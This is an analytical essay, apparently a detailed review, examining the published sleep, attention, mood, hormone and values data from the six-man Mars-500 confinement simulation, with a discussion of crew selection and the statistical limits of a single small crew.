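Crewmember *f* made 61% of all the errors. In their psychological paper, Basner and colleagues attribute 64% of the lapses and 48% of the false starts to him, and they describe him as the only man with impaired performance. Footage from the laptop's camera supports this. Human raters saw signs of sleepiness in the face during 51 of the 888 tests, of which 39 were *f*'s and ten were *e*'s.

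For the other men, the improvement is hard to see in the error counts. Together, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* made 168 errors in the first half of the mission and 170 in the second. Only *e* improved much, from 125 to 73. The four men made so few errors that they had little room to improve, so their reaction times may be a better guide. But people who try to respond faster also tend to make more false starts, so some of the gain in speed could have come from that trade-off.

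Each man's errors also didn't follow his sleep closely. Crewmember *a* slept an hour more per day in the last quarter than in the first and made slightly more errors, but the increase was so small that it could easily be chance. Crewmember *e*'s errors nearly doubled in the second quarter, while his sleep was getting longer. He made his fewest errors in the last quarter, although his depressive symptoms had increased by then, so low mood did not slow his reactions.

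### Did lost sleep cause *f*'s errors?

In laboratory studies, when people sleep less than seven hours a day for many days, their performance gets steadily worse, and at six hours or less they make more and more errors of attention. Crewmember *f* was the only man whose recorded sleep averaged under seven hours. He also looked sleepy on video and gave the highest ratings for tiredness. Basner and colleagues conclude that his results are consistent with chronic partial sleep loss throughout the mission.

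His own record adds some support. Between the first and third quarters, his sleep fell by 28 minutes a day and his errors rose by a third. In the last quarter, he slept a little more and made fewer errors.

Short sleep can't be the whole explanation, though, because *e* slept less than *f* in the first quarter but made only one-fourth as many errors. Perhaps *f* was more vulnerable to lost sleep, or was awake for some of the time that the wrist sensor recorded as sleep. He may also have had slower reactions to begin with. The cut-off for a lapse is the same for everyone, so a naturally slow man would have lapses even when rested. Tests from before the mission could have settled this, but the published results begin after the hatch closed.

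The seven-hour threshold also separates *f* from the others less cleanly than it seems to, because *c* and *e* fall below it too after correction for the wrist sensor's usual error.

After each test the men were asked whether they had found it difficult. Crewmember *f* said yes after 38 of his 148 tests, far more often than anyone else. But he averaged more than five errors a test, so he must have done badly on many tests he did not call difficult, and mission control could not have relied on him to report the problem.

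### Alertness and reasoning

Ability hardly affects results on the PVT-B, so the test can't distinguish a good thinker from a poor one. Basner's group caution that it doesn't reflect every aspect of thinking that lost sleep affects. The three-minute test predicts performance in a simulated luggage-screening task, but that task also depends on staying attentive to a screen.

A bad score is probably more informative than a good one. Someone who can't keep his attention on a red rectangle for three minutes is likely to have trouble following a long argument. The test therefore gives some reason to worry about *f*'s thinking, but only weak evidence that the other five were thinking well.

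### Emotional pictures

Wang and colleagues looked for changes in emotion by showing the men photographs from the International Affective Picture System, a standard collection with published typical ratings. The pictures ranged from babies and puppies to snakes and accidents. In eight sessions from day 64 to day 512, the men saw each picture for six seconds and rated it from 1 to 9 for pleasantness and for arousal. Each session used 50 pictures, of which 15 appeared every time and 35 were new.

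The men came to rate the new unpleasant pictures less negatively. On days 366 and 421, the gap between their ratings of pleasant and unpleasant pictures had narrowed and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.052). Wang's team saw the change in five of the six men, but saw no such shift for pleasant or neutral pictures. Arousal ratings stayed level.

The team explain the shift as a defence by men under growing stress, who did not want to face images that might make them feel worse and so rated those images more favourably. If so, a more favourable rating would be a sign that a man was doing badly.

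The change is less certain than this explanation makes it seem. Ratings of the different kinds of picture changed differently over time (p = 0.017), but the team found no significant difference when it compared ratings of the unpleasant pictures session by session. The team graphed the ratings but gave no number for the size of the shift.

Each session used seven new unpleasant pictures, so a milder batch on day 421 would have produced the same result as a change in the men. Judging by the published ratings, the average for a batch of seven would typically stray by only about 0.2 points. But these six men may not have reacted as the original raters did, and a physician may look at a picture of an injury calmly. The 15 repeated pictures are a useful check, and the men's ratings of those did not change. However, only five of them were unpleasant, and the men may have remembered and repeated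 their earlier answers.

Worse mood went with higher ratings for the new unpleasant pictures (a correlation of 0.47), as the team expected, but also with lower ratings for the new pleasant ones (−0.67). Worse mood therefore went with ratings nearer the middle of the scale, which looks more like dulled feeling or boredom with the task than a defence against unpleasant images. The pattern could also come from lasting differences between the men, if those with the lowest mood tended to mark the middle of the scale throughout.

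Two features of the design add to the uncertainty. The first session took place two months after the hatch closed, so there is no record of how the men rated such pictures before confinement. Yue Wang, the paper's first author, was also one of the six crewmembers it studied.

### Hormones

The same team measured four hormones in blood that the crew drew before breakfast on eight days of the mission. They also had samples from a week before the hatch closed and a week after it opened. The table shows the crew's averages for three of the hormones on selected days.

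| Hormone | A week before | Day 168 | Day 249 | Day 300 | Day 510 | A week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serotonin (ng/ml) | 239 | 201 | 427 | 379 | 298 | 324 |
| Noradrenaline (pg/ml) | 413 | 506 | 782 | 873 | 624 | 623 |
| Cortisol (µg/dl) | 18.4 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 23.8 | 15.8 |

Serotonin more than doubled between days 168 and 249, and noradrenaline peaked on day 300 at about twice its starting level. A week after the men came out, serotonin was still 36% above its starting level and noradrenaline 51% above. Cortisol rose and fell without a clear pattern until day 510, when it peaked at 29% above its starting level. Dopamine fell slightly around day 249, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.067).

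Wang's team link the rise in serotonin and noradrenaline to the simulated landing, which brought new and demanding work. The timing fits only partly. Day 249 was six days before the landing, when the crew were loading the lander, and noradrenaline was highest a month after the landing party had rejoined the others. The team report that the men were enthusiastic around the landing and bored and low afterwards. If noradrenaline was high in both periods, we can't tell from its level which mood they were in.

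The correlations between hormones and mood are similarly hard to interpret. Higher noradrenaline went with more vigour (0.33) and with more overall mood disturbance (0.41), even though the formula for mood disturbance subtracts vigour.

The measurements also have weaknesses. The team had only enough plasma to test each sample once. Most serotonin in the blood comes from the gut and does not enter the brain, so blood serotonin levels are a poor guide to brain chemistry. Cortisol normally peaks in the morning by the body's own clock, but *b* was on a 25-hour cycle, so he could have given his 7:00 sample at almost any point in his biological day.

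Yuan and colleagues reported that confinement in the 105-day run did not change the crew's stress hormones or ratings of stress. Any effects might take longer to appear. But the crew's average also did not reflect every man, since Gushin's group found that cortisol rose in two of them when they gained more autonomy.

### Mood and confusion

Wang kept a log during the mission, and his team combined it with interviews of the whole crew to describe how the men's mood changed. The men were happy for the first two or three months, then found the mission monotonous until the approach of the landing cheered them up. The next four or five months were bad, and most of the men lost interest in talking and shut themselves in their compartments. Their mood recovered in the last two or three months, but they also became more impatient with requests from outside.

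Polar researchers use the term "third-quarter phenomenon" for a slump after the midpoint of a mission. People realise that they still have half the time to go, and their mood and relationships suffer. Wang's team believe the crew went through something similar, but Basner and colleagues looked for the effect in their own psychological and behavioural data and did not find it.

Basner's group has the better data on mood, with 74 weekly questionnaires per man to Wang's eight. In Wang's data, vigour and overall mood disturbance were both at their worst on day 366, in the third quarter. In Basner's, vigour in the third quarter averaged 48.6 out of 100, almost the same as for the whole mission, and overall mood disturbance hardly changed throughout. Wang's result may therefore reflect one bad day rather than a third-quarter slump. Still, some of the men reported almost nothing unpleasant whatever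 happened, so a real slump might barely have shown in the weekly questionnaires.

Confusion was the only negative mood scale that clearly rose in Basner's data. The crew's average was 4.6 out of 100 in each of the first two quarters, 6.9 in the third and 7.7 in the last (p < 0.0001). The score rose by two-thirds, but that was only 3.1 points, which is weak evidence that confinement clouded the men's minds. The questionnaire spreads 37 adjectives over six scales and offers five answers for each adjective, so moving one answer up one step adds about four points to a typical scale. The average increase was therefore less than one step on one adjective per man.

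The scores also do not match the results of the attention test. Crewmember *b* made the fewest errors but had the second-highest average rating for confusion, at 13.2, behind *e* at 13.8. Crewmember *f* made fifteen times as many errors as *b* but rated his confusion at 1.4. Evidently, either feeling confused and reacting slowly were different things in this crew, or the men differed in how willing they were to admit to confusion. Some confusion would be understandable in *b*, whose sleep times kept shifting around the clock.

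### Memory, decisions and docking

A better test would give the men problems to solve and score their answers. The teams led by Basner, Wang and Johannes did not do this. Basner's group mention docking a spacecraft as a task in which lapses like *f*'s could be dangerous, but did not measure how well anyone docked. When Johannes and colleagues tried to validate their proximity sensors as a measure of cohesion, they regretted "a noticeable lack of any objective performance measures or team-based tasks" that could have shown how well the crew worked together.

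Researchers did test the men's thinking. ESA planned a study of loneliness and stress in which the crew would do simple cognitive tasks on a notebook computer. Wang's team also cite a 2013 study by Schneider and colleagues of how exercise during Mars-500 affected cognitive performance and activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and self-control. But simple computer tasks, and the effects of exercise on them, are very different from reasoning about a difficult question.

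Researchers who tested other isolated groups found little harm. In *Neuropsychological effects of isolation and physical exercise*, six volunteers spent 120 days in a simulated space mission. Their cortisol rose and their brains' electrical activity fell, but their cognitive performance and mood remained stable. At the Antarctic station Concordia, Abeln (2015) recorded brain activity and gave cognitive tests every six weeks, and found no effect of isolation on performance. Mood stayed steady in people who exercised regularly but worsened in those who were inactive.

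These results are mildly reassuring, but the 520-day run lasted more than four times as long as the 120-day experiment, and stable scores on standard tests would not show that a group could still argue well. Mars-500 provides little evidence on whether long confinement dulls reasoning. The results also suggest caution about brain recordings, because brain activity can change without any measurable change in what people can do.

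### What the men valued

More is known about the crew's values. Sandal and Bye (2015), in *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, gave the six men a monthly questionnaire on their personal values, the broad aims that motivate people. It drew on a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which benevolence is concern for the people one is close to, universalism is concern for everyone and for nature, and self-direction is independence in thought and action. According to ESA, the researchers also planned to compare each man's values with his mood, sleep and cortisol.

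During the mission, the men came to value self-direction more and benevolence less. In *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions*, Sandal, Smith and colleagues compared them with the 105-day crew and with 12 cosmonauts on the Space Station. Benevolence declined in all three groups, and self-direction rose in both simulations. The 520-day crew also came to value tradition and stimulation (the wish for novelty and challenge) less. The men blamed some of the tension among them on differences in benevolence.

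The fall in benevolence is one of the more credible changes in Mars-500 because it recurred in other crews, although the same research group studied them all. Its meaning is less certain. After a year with the same five people, a man may rate caring for those around him lower because he is tired of them, without caring less about people in general. The greater weight on self-direction could likewise be a sensible response to long communication delays, since a crew that has to manage alone has reason to value independence.

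Evidence from the Space Station suggests that such shifts can be temporary. *Personal values among crew members during long-duration space missions* followed twelve people who spent four to six months on the station. Benevolence became less important to them during the missions and power more important, but their values were stable from before the missions to after them. *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation* followed the four people in the 180-day Chinese experiment, who instead attached steadily less importance to power. Confinement may therefore change what people say they value, but not in the same direction for every crew.

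A values questionnaire is the closest thing in this research to a measure of moral judgement, though still not a close match. It records how important a man says loyalty or independence is to him. It doesn't show how he would decide when the two conflict, or whether he would reconsider after hearing a good argument for the other side.

Sandal also studied groupthink, which bears more directly on openness to correction. *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS* set out to examine whether the 520-day crew saw their values as converging and whether they blamed less of their tension on differences as time passed. In the 105-day run, Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011) had found no significant convergence in values.

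Both signs of groupthink are indirect. Men may come to agree because they have argued a matter out properly, and a crew with very different values may still ignore an objection. A direct test would give the crew a plan with a flaw that only one man knew about, and record whether the others changed the plan when he pointed it out. None of these studies included such a test, or a task in which the men had to defend an argument or judge a moral dilemma.

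## Could the men who coped well have been picked out beforehand?

Choosing a crew carefully helps only if someone can predict how each candidate will adapt to confinement. The organisers of Mars-500 tried to do this with medical and psychological screening. All six men passed, but by Basner's count four of them still developed problems.

The screening may still have helped. Nobody left early, and the rejected applicants might have fared much worse. But the agencies never confined the people they turned down, so there is no group to compare the six with.

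### How the agencies chose the crew

In the first of two recruitment rounds, in 2008, ESA looked for Europeans for both the 105-day and the 520-day run, and more than 5,600 people applied. ESA invited 32 of them to Cologne for a medical examination, an interview with a panel of five, and a psychological test that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) also uses to select pilots. Henning Soll, a DLR psychologist on the panel, said they wanted emotionally stable team workers who were open to other cultures and could put up with a spartan life. They also wanted people whose personalities would combine well.

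Eight men went on to Moscow for several days of heart recordings, X-rays, ultrasound scans, blood tests and appointments with specialists, including a psychologist. According to ESA's *Step closer to crew selection for simulated Mars mission* (2008), these were the same medical examinations given to "spaceflight participants", paying visitors who usually stay on the Space Station for about ten days. ESA planned to choose two crewmembers and two backups from the eight for the 105-day run.

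ESA advertised again in October 2009, this time for the 520-day run alone. *Volunteers wanted for simulated 520-day Mars mission* (2009) asked for healthy, motivated people aged 20 to 50 with work experience in medicine, biology or engineering, and gave them 16 days to apply. DLR reports that 300 people applied. ESA shortlisted four and chose two. One of the two it did not choose had already trained as a backup for the 105-day run. Russia named three men for the crew and a fourth as a backup. Softpedia reports more than 6,000 applicants from 40 countries, presumably across several calls.

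The Russian article *Результаты медицинского отбора испытателей для участия в длительных модельных исследованиях по программе*, on the medical selection, reports that illness was common among the volunteers, aged 25 to 45, and that the standard selection methods were highly effective. That is reassuring about the crew's health, but it doesn't show that the methods could predict who would sleep badly in the fourth month.

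Crewmember *b* shows how screening could miss a problem. Mission managers told Basner and colleagues that extensive screening had ensured he had no sleep disorder. But staying up late and catching up on sleep during the day seemed normal to him, so he could truthfully have told an examiner that he slept well. Examiners would have done better to ask when he went to bed on holiday, and better still to record his sleep at home for a few weeks.

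Applicants also had a reason to hide weaknesses. Each volunteer stood to earn about $99,000, according to *Final Crew Unveiled for Record Mock Mars Mission*.

Screening also makes it harder to find predictors afterwards. Suppose emotional stability protects people in confinement. If the examiners accept only very stable candidates, the six who go in will hardly differ in stability, so their differences in coping must come from something else. A trait can therefore predict nothing within the crew even if it matters a great deal among applicants. In Mars-500, each agency also screened its own men, and Basner's team could not tell how comparable the standards were.

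### Differences, stability and foresight

The published data are much better evidence that the men reacted differently to confinement, and that these differences lasted while they were inside, than that anyone could have foreseen the differences.

The sleep records, error counts and mood ratings leave little doubt that the men differed. These differences were mostly stable, although *e*'s sleep changed a good deal. Lasting differences between the men accounted for more than half of the variation in their self-ratings. But Basner's team calculated that stability only from weeks inside the facility, so a man might have been consistent for 74 weeks because of something that happened in the first, such as the routine he fell into or a disagreement with a crewmate.

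Basner and colleagues call most of the men's reactions "phenotypic", meaning that the reactions look like lasting traits of the person. But they say researchers still have to identify the markers that would predict such reactions. They had little data from before the mission, mainly a questionnaire on social desirability and two or three nights of wrist recordings per man.

Those few nights allow a small test. The table gives the average time at which each man fell asleep 8 to 16 days before the hatch closed and during his first four weeks inside. Both averages are calculated from the figures that Basner's group published.

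| Man | Before the mission | First four weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 22:55 | 00:53 | 1 h 59 min later |
| *b* | 01:26 | 03:46 | 2 h 20 min later |
| *c* | 02:01 | 00:56 | 1 h 6 min earlier |
| *d* | 23:19 | 00:02 | 43 min later |
| *e* | 00:06 | 01:35 | 1 h 29 min later |
| *f* | 01:29 | 01:04 | 25 min earlier |

Before the mission, *c* fell asleep later than anyone else. An examiner looking for an evening type whose sleep might drift would have picked him, but he was one of the two men whose sleep gave no trouble. Basner's group see signs of an evening type in *b*, who fell asleep 70 minutes later on his second night than on his first. But *c* also fell asleep 65 minutes later on his second night, and the times *d* fell asleep on his two nights differed by almost two hours. It would have been hard to single out *b* without the later record, which makes his two nights look like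 a warning.

### Personality and coping style

Researchers in Moscow looked for an explanation in the men's personalities. One team gave them motivation tests, a version of the Lüscher colour test, and a task on a device called a mirror coordinograph. The team used the results to sort the men into two groups by their style of responding to stress, which it called "control" and "search".

The team also found that the men with the "control" style had trouble falling asleep both before the simulated landing and before the end of the mission, while those with the "search" style had trouble only before the end. But the finer structure of sleep was more stable in the "control" group, which the team took as a sign that the mechanisms producing sleep were intact.

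It isn't clear from this evidence which style an agency should prefer, because one group had trouble falling asleep more often but slept more steadily. Finding a difference between the groups is also unsurprising, because the six men slept so differently that any division into two groups would show some difference in sleep. The result would count as a forecast only if the men had taken the tests before confinement and the team had fixed the groups before looking at anyone's sleep. One of the six crewmembers was also an author of the study.

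Other work in Moscow dealt with the men's stress resistance, personal growth and locus of control, which is how far a person believes that events depend on his own actions. Locus of control might help or hinder coping. When mission control sets the timetable, a man who expects to control events may cope by organising his own days, or he may resent every instruction. Either outcome would seem natural afterwards, so researchers need to predict the effect of such a trait in advance.

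A later analysis of Mars-500 linked how the men communicated to their anxiety and their social status within the crew. An examiner can test applicants for anxiety, but they have no status in the crew until it forms, so no test of individuals could measure that status beforehand.

### Vulnerability to lost sleep

A test from sleep laboratories has a better record as a predictor. People whose attention lapses most during one night without sleep tend to lapse most during another, so an agency could keep each candidate awake for a night and give him the attention test.

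However, such a test measures how losing sleep affects a person, and an agency also needs to know whether he will lose sleep during the mission. Crewmember *f*'s trouble began with insomnia and *b*'s with the timing of his sleep, while *e*'s seems to have been mainly with his mood. A candidate could do very well in the laboratory and still develop any of these problems.

Basner's group also cite research on whether genes contribute to this vulnerability, including a study of how quickly performance worsens in twins kept awake. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more closely than fraternal twins do in how quickly their performance worsens, genes probably play a part. But the comparison doesn't identify the genes, so an examiner wouldn't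 know which ones to test for.

Other studies propose particular genes as markers. Researchers have linked a variant of *PER3*, a body-clock gene, to the structure of sleep and to performance while awake, and a variant of *DQB1*, an immune-system gene, to sleepiness and fatigue. But people who feel sleepy don't always perform badly, so a marker for sleepiness may not show whose attention will fail.

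In their paper on the crew's sleep, Basner's group described the search for such markers as still under way, and choosing a crew by them would still be unwise in 2026. In many fields, links between single genes and behaviour that appeared in small samples have disappeared in larger ones. Even a marker that reliably predicted how people handle nights without sleep in the laboratory might not predict how they handle months of confinement. Mars-500 can't be used to test this because the team was unable to collect genetic markers from the crew.

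### A trial period

An agency could instead confine the candidates for a trial period and see how they cope. Basner and colleagues suggest that a trial much shorter than 520 days might reveal individual vulnerabilities, because most of the men's reactions appeared early and persisted.

Their figures give some idea of how short a trial could be. In the average self-rating, steady differences between the men (*B*) made up 0.55 of the variation and changes within each man (*W*) the other 0.45. If the changes within a man are random ups and downs, averaging his ratings over *n* weeks reduces *W* to *W* ÷ *n*. After four weeks, the share that comes from steady differences is

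0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45 ÷ 4) = 0.83

A month of ratings would therefore rank the men quite reliably, provided that nobody's condition drifted later on.

A month would have been more than enough to notice the change in *b*'s sleep, since he was falling asleep after 4:00 within 16 days. Basner's group report that in the first month *b* fell asleep 3 hours 22 minutes later than before the mission, and *a* 1 hour 59 minutes later. The nightly and weekly figures in the same paper imply a shift of only about 2 hours 20 minutes for *b*, but that was still the largest in the crew.

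It is harder to say what the limit should have been. A limit of two hours would have caught *b* and missed *a* by a minute. A limit low enough to catch *a* comfortably would have come close to catching *e*, who stayed on a 24-hour day throughout. Before the mission, *d*'s bedtime could vary by almost two hours between two nights, so setting any limit would require a better record of how each candidate normally sleeps.

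Crewmember *f* would have stood out as well. At the error rates of the first quarter, he would have made about 38 errors on the eight attention tests in a month, compared with 9 for *e*, the next highest.

A trial would have worked less well for *e*. The crew's average depression score in the first quarter was 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and nearly all of it came from him, so his own average must have been about 8 or 9. That is only about 5 points on the original questionnaire, below the level of mild depression. An examiner would have seen a man who reported a few more symptoms than his companions, and might reasonably have put it down to candour. His score worsened more than eight months in, and the same calculation gives about 18 for the third quarter. Most of the increase in *a*'s daytime sleep also came in the second half.

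In a short trial, the end is also always near. The crew became livelier in the last 20 days, apparently because they were looking forward to getting out, and most days of a 30-day trial would be like that. The opening weeks were also unusual, because the men were busier and slept less than they did later. A trial of about three months would at least cover the steep early fall in activity. A two-week trial would have ended just before *b*'s bedtime passed 4:00. The 105-day run was long enough to serve as a trial, but it had a different crew.

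Living together might also reveal bad relationships. Bernd Johannes, who led the study with the radio sensors and had spent 110 days in isolation in Moscow, told DLR that likes and dislikes usually become entrenched. If so, a dislike that appears in the first month is worth taking seriously. But he also compared a crew to a marriage, because nobody can tell at the start whether it will last. And if an agency replaces one man after the trial, the new crew hasn't been tested together.

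The number of candidates needed could be a problem too. If only two in six people cope without problems, as Basner counted, an agency would have to confine about 18 people to find a crew of six. It would also turn away men like *a* and *b*, who made the fewest errors of attention.

### Explaining six known outcomes

Now that the results are public, it is easy to find something that separates *c* and *d* from the other four, and it means very little. There are 15 ways to choose two men from six. A trait with no bearing on confinement, such as shoe size, has a 1 in 15 chance of placing *c* and *d* above everyone else and the same chance of placing them below. Researchers who tried ten such traits, each unrelated to the others, would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one that separated the two men perfectly:

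1 − (13 ÷ 15)^10 = 0.76

Mars-500 included 21 psychology experiments, and Basner's group alone collected sixteen self-ratings. There were therefore many opportunities for some result to match the men who coped well by coincidence. There are even more if researchers can also choose what counts as coping, because one, two or four of the men did well depending on the measure.

In a fair test, researchers would examine the candidates before confinement, write down which of them they expected to struggle and how, and keep the prediction from everyone else involved until the crew came out. A perfect forecast for one crew of six would be encouraging but could easily be luck, because someone picking two men at random would name the right two once in 15 attempts. Perfect forecasts for two different crews would happen by luck only once in 225 attempts.

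## How much can six volunteers show?

Even if every measurement from Mars-500 is accurate, the results may not apply to anyone else. The experiment had only six men, all in one crew, and nobody outside followed the same routine for comparison. Most of the evidence about their moods is self-reported. Some of these concerns have good answers, but the answers support some findings much better than others.

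### Two men out of six

By Basner's count, two of the six coped well. Suppose that a fixed proportion *p* of all the people who could pass the screening would cope well, and that the six men were a random draw from them. A 95% confidence interval contains the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with the result. At its lower end, a crew of six would include two or more people who coped well only 2.5% of the time:

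1 − (1 − *p*)^6 − 6*p*(1 − *p*)^5 = 0.025, so *p* = 0.04

At its upper end, a crew would include two or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^6 + 6*p*(1 − *p*)^5 + 15*p*^2(1 − *p*)^4 = 0.025, so *p* = 0.78

The true proportion could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. An agency might then have to confine between 8 and about 140 people to find a crew of six, rather than the 18 that Basner's count suggests.

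The fact that none of the six men withdrew is no more conclusive. If each man had a probability *p* of leaving early, the chance that all six would stay is (1 − *p*)^6, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 0.46. So the result is compatible with a withdrawal rate of up to about 46%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, and the six men were not a random sample. They had volunteered, and three agencies had selected them by standards that may have differed. An agency with stricter or looser standards could get a rate outside either interval.

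### Many measurements of the same six men

The experiment's 888 attention tests and 4.4 million minutes of wrist recordings provide a great deal of evidence, but only about six people.

The sleep data give a much more precise average for one crewmember than for similar men in general. Basner and colleagues report that crewmember *f* averaged 6.54 hours a day with a standard error of 0.04, so apart from any bias in the sensor, his true average was probably within 5 minutes of that figure. The crew as a whole averaged 7.39 hours with a standard error of 0.20. As an estimate for similar men in the same conditions, that gives a 95% interval from about 6.9 to 7.9 hours, or half an hour either way. Recording the same men for another 520 days would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from which six men took part.

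The weekly self-ratings have the same limit. Using the same split as before (0.55 for steady differences, 0.45 for changes within each man), the uncertainty in the crew's average from 74 forms each, expressed as a variance, is

0.55 ÷ 6 + 0.45 ÷ (6 × 74) = 0.092 + 0.001

Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which more forms can't reduce. The 444 forms provide about as much information about how the average person would feel as one form from each of 11 people.

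The crew's sleep rose between the first and last quarters of the mission with p < 0.0001, which is strong evidence that these six men, taken together, slept more. We can test whether other men would do the same by treating each man's change as a single observation. The six changes range from a loss of about 20 minutes a day to a gain of well over an hour. The average is a gain of 36 minutes, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2 minutes to a gain of 73, and p is about 0.06. The best-known result of Mars-500 is therefore only suggestive evidence about people who weren't in it.

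### One crew

The calculations so far overstate the evidence because they treat the six men as if each had been confined separately. The men shared the same lamps, timetable, controllers and companions, so a single cause could affect several of them. For example, a good commander might have kept all six from leaving, or one bad quarrel might have driven out two.

If crewmates' outcomes resemble each other, with a correlation of *r* between any two of them, then *n* people in one crew are worth this many independent people:

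*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.2, the six men count as three independent subjects, and if *r* is 1, they count as one. Nobody can estimate *r* from Mars-500, because that would require comparing several crews. For anything that belongs to the crew as a whole, such as how rarely its members quarrelled or how well they got on with mission control, the sample size is one whatever the value of *r*.

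Living together can also make people behave more differently from one another. If one man already does most of the complaining, the others may feel less need to, and if two men are at the centre of every conversation, someone else will be less involved. Some of the contrast between *d* and *e* may therefore have come from their roles in this particular group, and *e* might have fared differently with other companions.

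### What six people can establish

Some claims need only one case, though. Crewmember *d*'s record is enough to show that a person can stay active and sleep well in long confinement. Crewmember *b*'s record shows that medical screening can miss a man whose sleep schedule will drift. Both findings are useful for planning a mission.

A crew of six is also likely to reveal any common problem. If a problem affects 30% of people, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of six has it is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. The chance drops to 26% for a problem that affects 5% of people and to 6% for one that affects 1%. Mars-500 is therefore reasonably good evidence that disturbed sleep is a common risk, but it provides almost no evidence about rare breakdowns such as psychosis or violence, which could be far more dangerous on a real voyage.

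The finding that people differ in lasting ways also still holds, but the size of those differences is uncertain, because six averages give a poor estimate of how widely people vary. If such averages follow a bell curve, the true variance between people could be about 0.4 to 6 times what the six men showed. Lasting differences, which Basner's team estimated to account for 55% of the variation in self-ratings, could then account for about a third to nearly nine-tenths of it. Even a third would be too much to ignore when choosing a crew. But this calculation takes the ratings at face value, and part of the lasting difference may be in what the men were willing to say.

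### Did *e* suffer more, or say more?

Before the mission, the men completed the social desirability scale, which has 16 true-or-false statements. A man scores a point for each answer that makes him look good, and Basner and colleagues converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores beside three of the men's average ratings during the mission, also out of 100.

| Man | Desirability score | Flattering answers out of 16 | Depression | Stress | Tiredness |
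|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 81 | 13 | 0 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| *b* | 69 | 11 | 0 | 0.3 | 12.2 |
| *c* | 56 | 9 | 0 | 21.5 | 41.8 |
| *d* | 56 | 9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| *e* | 25 | 4 | 12.1 | 31.1 | 37.2 |
| *f* | 81 | 13 | 0.5 | 31.5 | 42.3 |

Crew member *e* reported the most distress and was also the least inclined to describe himself favorably. He may have suffered more than the others, or several of them may have felt much as he did without saying so. Basner's team acknowledge that they can't tell whether he was the only man with symptoms of depression.

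The depression scores give some reason to suspect the second. Crewmembers *a*, *b* and *c* ticked no symptoms in 74 weeks, although the list includes ordinary ones such as irritability, indecision and a change in appetite. It would be remarkable if three healthy men in a sealed habitat had gone that long without any of them.

But the desirability score is a poor guide to what the other men reported. Crewmembers *a* and *f* had the same score, yet *a* reported no stress and *f* reported the most in the crew. Crewmembers *c* and *d* also had the same score, but *c*'s tiredness rating was nearly five times *d*'s. If a wish to look good had governed the answers, *f* should have reported fewer problems than most of the crew. The score may matter more for depression, which carries a stigma, than for tiredness, which anyone can admit to, and *f* did report hardly any symptoms of depression.

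The low score is also ambiguous. Basner's team note that a high score can come from an overly favourable opinion of oneself as well as from a wish to impress. By the same reasoning, a low score can come from a poor opinion of oneself. Guilt and a feeling of being punished were among *e*'s most frequent symptoms, and a man prone to such feelings would readily admit to faults on a questionnaire. Those feelings might then explain his answers on both forms, and the low score would be weak evidence that he was more candid.

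Measures that don't rely on self-report can settle part of the question. They clearly support *f*'s reports, since his wrist sensor, reaction times and face all showed that he was tired. They also give some support to *e*'s. He made more attention errors than anyone except *f*, looked sleepy on camera more often than the remaining four, and had the largest change in sleep. But none of these measures mood, and his errors fell as his reported symptoms rose. The measures also show changes in *a*'s and *b*'s sleep that neither man reported on the depression list. Most likely, *e* had a harder time than *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, but by less than the gap of 12 points to zero suggests.

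To go further, researchers would need physical measures of stress for each man. Basner's team didn't measure hormones, and Wang's team measured them but published only crew averages. Yuan and colleagues report individual results from the 180-day Chinese experiment. One of the four volunteers had higher stress and anxiety than the others, along with raised cortisol, a raised level of a protein that signals inflammation, and a peak of tension in the jaw muscles. A difference in candour therefore can't fully explain why that volunteer reported more stress.

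The review *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine* recommends combining questionnaires with behavioural and physiological measures because astronauts are reluctant to let others monitor their emotions. The Mars-500 crew may have shared this reluctance. Two of the six had worked in training astronauts or cosmonauts, and a man in that line of work might leave a depression form blank to protect his career.

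### No comparison group

The 22 adults who helped test the wrist sensor were not a control group, because each took part for only 15 days. A proper control group would have been similar men who followed the same timetable and took the same tests for 17 months while living in an ordinary building. Without one, the effects of confinement are hard to separate from those of repeated testing, a dull job or getting older.

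Changes that reverse at a known moment suffer less from this problem. Neither age nor familiarity with the tests would make men suddenly livelier 20 days before the hatch opened. Those factors could more easily explain slow trends, such as the rise in confusion or the small rise in depressive symptoms.

All six were men, so the results can't show how women or a mixed crew would fare. Mars-500 was fairly typical in both its size and its lack of women. *Effects of isolated, confined and extreme environments on parameters of the immune system* reviewed 23 studies in artificial habitats and found a median of 6 participants. In the studies that reported sex, about a fifth of participants were women on average.

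All six men were free to leave, and none did. Ellen Ellis, who finished a year-long NASA simulation in 2026, called it "captivity of our own free will", according to Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026). A volunteer who stays has judged that staying is better than leaving, and leaving Mars-500 meant giving up in front of the world's press. Even *e* stayed to the end, so finishing is a low standard for coping.

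A real crew would also attract public attention, so Basner's group count it among the simulation's realistic features. The attention may well have kept the men from giving up. But it also gave them a reason to present themselves well, since their names were public and each man knew readers would try to guess which letter was his.

### Other long confinements

Other crews can at least enlarge the count of people who stayed or left.

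| Simulation | Days inside | People | Left early |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFINCSS-99 | 240 for one group, 110 for two | 12 | 1, after a quarrel |
| Mars-500 | 520 | 6 | 0 |
| SIRIUS-19 | 120 | 6 | 0 |
| SIRIUS-21 | 240 or 254 | 6 | 1, injured |
| CHAPEA 1 | 378 | 4 | 0 |
| SIRIUS-23 | 366 | 6 | 0 |
| CHAPEA 2 | 378 | 4 | 0 |

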